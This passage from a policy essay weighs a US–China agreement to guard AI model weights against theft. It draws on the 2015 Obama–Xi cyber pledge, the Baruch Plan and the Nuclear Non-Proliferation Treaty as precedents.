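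The promise was also easy to break without getting caught. Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016), in *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, thought such an agreement would need both sides to accept a method of identifying violations, so that a guilty state would admit what it had done. The 2015 pledge had no such method. According to Obama, Xi had told him he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. That was true, but it gave China an excuse for any theft the Americans later discovered.

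Harold and his colleagues at RAND also suggested that Washington might have to offer something in return. Xi said at the news conference that looser American export controls on civilian technology would help cooperation, but the pledge included no such concession, and the threat of sanctions seems to have been enough to secure it.

### Fewer break-ins, for disputed reasons

Nine months later the American security company FireEye checked its records for signs that China had changed its behaviour. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. The company counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations.

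FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives FireEye's count as more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's monthly chart shows active intrusions, so one that lasted several months is presumably counted in each of them. A Reuters report, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), put the drop at 90% in two years and took it as a sign that China was keeping its word.

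But the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and suggested that China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment at the summit. The pledge can't have caused a fall that was already under way, though it may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards.

Xi's reforms of the army are one explanation. He was bringing scattered hacking units under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, FireEye's findings suggest that these reforms were the main cause and American pressure played a supporting role. An article in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, describes how the state oil company CNOOC asked military intelligence in 2012 for information on American oil and gas companies to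 strengthen its position in negotiations. The article argues that the army has since concentrated on military operations, while commercial spying has moved to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

Some former officials and security experts doubted that China's central government had ever cared much about purely commercial spying, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. If they were right, Xi gave up very little by signing. He may even have welcomed a reason to discipline officers who were selling stolen secrets on the side.

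The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, mostly among its own customers, so its figures can't distinguish groups that stopped from groups that learned to hide. FireEye described one group that replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new tools were designed to avoid detection. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote three years after the pledge that Beijing had adapted its methods (Segal (2018)).

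American pressure could have caused part of the decline, even though the pledge didn't start it. The United States indicted the five officers on 19 May 2014, the month after FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions. FireEye's Kevin Mandia thought the threat of sanctions was one of several causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. But Xi's reforms were taking effect in the same months, so the dates can't show how much each contributed.

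By the end of 2018 the American government had decided that China was breaking the pledge. The Justice Department charged two hackers who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into companies that store and process other firms' data, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said this violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain also accused China of breaking promises to London and the G20, according to SecurityWeek.

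An indictment does not prove guilt, and in April of that year an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement (CNAS (2018)). It attributed this to the agreement's wording, which made violations hard to prove. For example, a Chinese agency that stole the design of an aircraft engine could say it was trying to learn what the American air force could do.

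### Why the pledge would work less well for weights

FireEye had difficulty telling whether stolen navigation data was taken for commercial or military use, because it could help both a company and an army. The motive would be even harder to determine with AI weights, because one model can do so many kinds of work. If Chinese spies stole a model that finds software flaws, the intelligence service could use it to break into foreign networks, and no outsider would know whether a Chinese company also had a copy. A pledge with the 2015 wording would permit the theft as long as the motive wasn't commercial.

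The two governments could remove the condition about motive and ban all theft of weights, but then the United States would have to give up something too. In 2015 Obama could say that his government didn't steal trade secrets for American companies. An American president is unlikely to say that American spies have no interest in China's most advanced models. A wider ban would therefore be less lopsided than the 2015 pledge, and harder for the United States to sign.

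A fall in break-ins would also be less reassuring for model weights than for trade secrets. Foreign companies hold millions of trade secrets, and a 90% reduction in hacking probably protects many of them. Only a few labs have leading models, and a spy needs to succeed only once to steal one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies try to steal a model ten times in a year, with a 10% chance of success each time. They have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If they then make only one attempt, but prepare it well enough to have a 50% chance of success, the number of attempts falls by 90% while the chance of theft falls only from 65% to 50%. Better security that cut the chance of success to 1% per attempt would reduce the overall chance of theft to about 10%, even if the spies still made all ten attempts.

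Security would also stop gangs, which a promise between governments doesn't bind. A government that has promised to guard its labs can't excuse a missing lock by explaining its motives. Judging a lab's defences is hard, but inspectors could at least examine what is in a building, whereas FireEye had to infer a government's intentions from the intruders it happened to catch.

Lohn recalls the optimism that followed the Obama–Xi meeting and says he hears less of it now. American officials who remember the 2015 agreement will probably want much more than a signature before they offer China anything in return for another promise not to steal.

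### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed a system under which nobody would have them. The Soviet Union, the laggard, had begun a crash programme to build its own bomb in August 1945. The proposal would have required it to abandon that programme, open its territory to foreign inspectors and let an international body take over its most important nuclear plants.

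A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had worked out most of the scheme that spring. Its members thought inspections alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium mines and reactors could switch from producing power to producing bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or run every dangerous stage of the work, starting with mining, and leave only harmless activities to national governments. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would know it meant to build a bomb and would have time to respond.

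President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. In his speech on 14 June he demanded guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, and insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, where it could expect to lose most votes to the United States and its friends.

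The order of steps gave the United States the last move:

1. Countries would agree on a treaty with inspections, international control and punishments.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and bring the dangerous plants under its control.
3. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

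Until the third step, the Soviet Union would have had inspectors in its mines and no bomb, while the United States would have kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. The plan set no date for that step. If Washington judged that the controls weren't yet good enough, it could keep its weapons after the Soviet Union had given up its means of catching up.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would discuss controls separately, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans objected that they would lose their bombs at once and have no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

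The Soviet Union had other objections. It was a closed country, and inspectors looking for uranium could also have found its factories and military bases, which American bombers might one day attack. International ownership of nuclear plants would have given foreigners a say in its economy. Stalin might have rejected even a fairer order of steps, because he wanted his own bomb and had little reason to trust the United Nations to protect him.

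On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued without result into 1948. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb, built with help from its spies, and ended the American monopoly that Baruch had been bargaining with.

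Stalin had lost very little by refusing. The United States didn't threaten to attack his nuclear plants or offer him anything soon in return for giving them up. It also guarded its own secrets without waiting for him to agree. In August 1946, during the talks, Truman signed a law that severely restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. American labs today are in a similar position, because they can harden their weights whatever Beijing decides.

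The plan required far more of the laggard than mutual hardening would. Stalin would have had to stop building the weapon, whereas China could guard its models and go on building better ones. The exchange would also be simpler now. Only the United States had bombs in 1946, so the two sides had no similar steps to take at the same time. The United States and China both have labs with valuable weights, and could move them into guarded buildings in the same month.

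An AI agreement could still repeat Baruch's mistake if China had to act first and wait for its reward. Suppose China had to let inspectors into its labs and stop spying on American ones, and the United States would lift some chip controls only once it was satisfied. Chinese officials would have to trust Washington to eventually say it was satisfied. Bessent's talk in May of spreading American best practices to the world gives them some reason for doubt.

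### How two superpowers kept the bomb from others

By 1968 the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, though only about a third as many as the United States. That year both countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These countries promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear materials. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate about disarmament.

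In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded through the treaty, much as two large companies might agree to keep new competitors out of a market. Every additional nuclear state would have reduced the power of both. Either superpower could have strengthened its own side by giving its allies nuclear weapons, but the other would probably have done the same, and both would have ended up with less influence over countries that could now defend themselves.

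Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from how the United States and the Soviet Union created and enforced the rules. West Germany was the main difficulty in the negotiations. The United States had planned a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles under shared control, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany some control over their use. The United States gave up the plan in the mid-1960s, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union had secured a West Germany without nuclear weapons, which it badly wanted.

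The two rivals also sometimes enforced the rules together. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test didn't take place. In the same decade the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Each superpower had the most influence over countries friendly to it, so each could restrain some countries that the other couldn't.

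The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a much better precedent for cooperation against terrorists than either of the other two cases. The United States and the Soviet Union had been opponents for twenty years and remained so, and Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) sees the safety of the most advanced AI systems as today's equivalent of the dangers on which the Cold War rivals worked together.

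But the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The treaty did not stop it from keeping and improving its weapons or from spying on American laboratories. It gave up only the freedom to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and it no longer much wanted to. It had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and stopped in 1959, but China had still tested a bomb in 1964 and become a dangerous neighbour.

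The treaty gave the Soviet Union, the laggard, a fairly large *T*, the gain from a smaller shared danger, with almost no *S*, the loss of stolen technology. An agreement to harden AI weights can't separate the two so cleanly. The treaty would be a closer match if it had also forced the Soviet Union to stop learning from American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union might not have signed it then.

Werbach also points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack an enemy's computers, are useful to armies and intelligence services, and that neither government is likely to give them up. This is less of an obstacle to hardening than to a ban on such uses, because both countries could keep the models for themselves, as the nuclear powers kept their bombs.

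The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with governments, which could negotiate, sign and admit inspectors, while terrorist groups do none of these things. A government that wants a bomb has to obtain or produce uranium or plutonium, but a thief can copy a model's weights over a network and give them to thousands of people. Protecting weights therefore has to succeed almost everywhere from the beginning. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and got the bomb, and North Korea joined, cheated and left.

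### A treaty for AI?

In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, host Sebastian Mallaby and Chris McGuire debated the nuclear treaty as a model for AI. Mallaby thought that Washington had faced a choice in 2022 between treating China as the main danger and focusing on the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states. He thought that by cutting off China's chips, Washington had made China unlikely to help prevent that spread. He would have told Beijing that both countries were going to have the technology and should control its spread together.

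He was most worried about open-weight models, and proposed that the United States and China agree to stop dangerous open releases. The two would supply AI only to countries that followed the same rule, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members access to civilian technology if they don't build bombs. He thought the two could impose this on everyone else, since other countries depend on American chips and only China has any hope of building a complete alternative.

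McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls, replied that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than staying well ahead of it. He said the Chinese saw arms control as a tactic the Americans had used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He added that China didn't join the nuclear treaty until 1992. But he agreed that no government wanted a freely available model that could make biological weapons, and thought that parts of the treaty's approach could work between fierce competitors without the United States giving China its best technology.

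The history of the treaty supports McGuire on that last point, since the superpowers agreed to it while remaining rivals and without sharing their weapons. It also supports Mallaby on another point, because in 1968 the United States was no longer trying to stop the Soviet Union from having a nuclear arsenal and could treat it as a partner in keeping other countries from getting one. American chip controls, however, are meant to hold China back in the same technology that Mallaby wants the two countries to guard together. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether an agreement would make them partners or help keep the technology from them.

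China's late entry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits both readings. China had the bomb in 1968 and could have joined as a recognised nuclear power, but it condemned the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to protect their monopoly. It accepted the same terms in 1992, when it had a larger arsenal and better relations with most of the world. If China does the same with AI, it might agree to strict rules only after it feels secure in its position, which could be too late to prevent the first serious theft of model weights.

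McGuire also mentioned permissive action links, a smaller Cold War measure that is closer to hardening than the treaty is. American engineers had developed these coded locks, which prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. He said the United States had cooperated quietly with the Russians on them because both countries wanted to keep thieves and rogue officers from using a weapon. The locks don't stop a weapon's owner from using it, and the Soviet Union didn't have to give up any American secrets to install them. Encrypted hardware for AI weights would have the same advantage for China if Chinese companies made it, but they would worry about hidden flaws if it came from the United States.

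The United States later paid directly for such security, helping Russia install fences, alarms and accounting systems at sites with nuclear material under a 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Russia accepted because it was nearly bankrupt and feared theft. But it kept Americans out of its warhead assembly plants, and it ended most of the work after relations collapsed in 2014. China isn't poor and would probably guard its best labs at least as closely, so the United States might have to limit its help to advice and money, without sending people into the labs.

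### When a laggard signs

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 but signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The main difference was that the plan would have stopped it from getting the bomb, while the treaty let it keep the bomb and go on catching up with the United States. It caught up in the number of warheads within about ten years. China could also continue to catch up after its 2015 cyber agreement with the United States, through its own research, by hiring foreign experts and by buying companies. Mutual hardening would leave China in a similar position, as long as it didn't come with limits on the models that Chinese labs may build. The exception would be a model that speeds up AI research so much that a country without a copy could never catch up.

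The laggard also has to lose something by refusing. China faced sanctions in 2015, and the Soviet Union in the 1960s faced the prospect of a nuclear-armed West Germany, but Stalin faced nothing comparable in 1946. It is less obvious what China would lose by refusing in 2026. The United States has already restricted the chips China most wants, so it has fewer new penalties to threaten. An offer to relax the existing ones might have more effect.

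Neither side had to go first in the two agreements that the laggard signed. Obama and Xi made the same promise on the same day, and the superpowers accepted their duties under a single treaty. A hardening agreement could work the same way if each country completed the same security measures by the same date.

Three cases can't establish a rule, and a government may sign for reasons unrelated to keeping its word. The 2015 promise appealed to China partly because the United States would struggle to prove a violation. If China readily agreed to stop stealing weights but wouldn't let anyone check how its own labs guarded theirs, the United States should expect a result much like that of 2015. If China were willing to show inspectors its guarded buildings, that would be much better evidence that it wanted to keep terrorists out.
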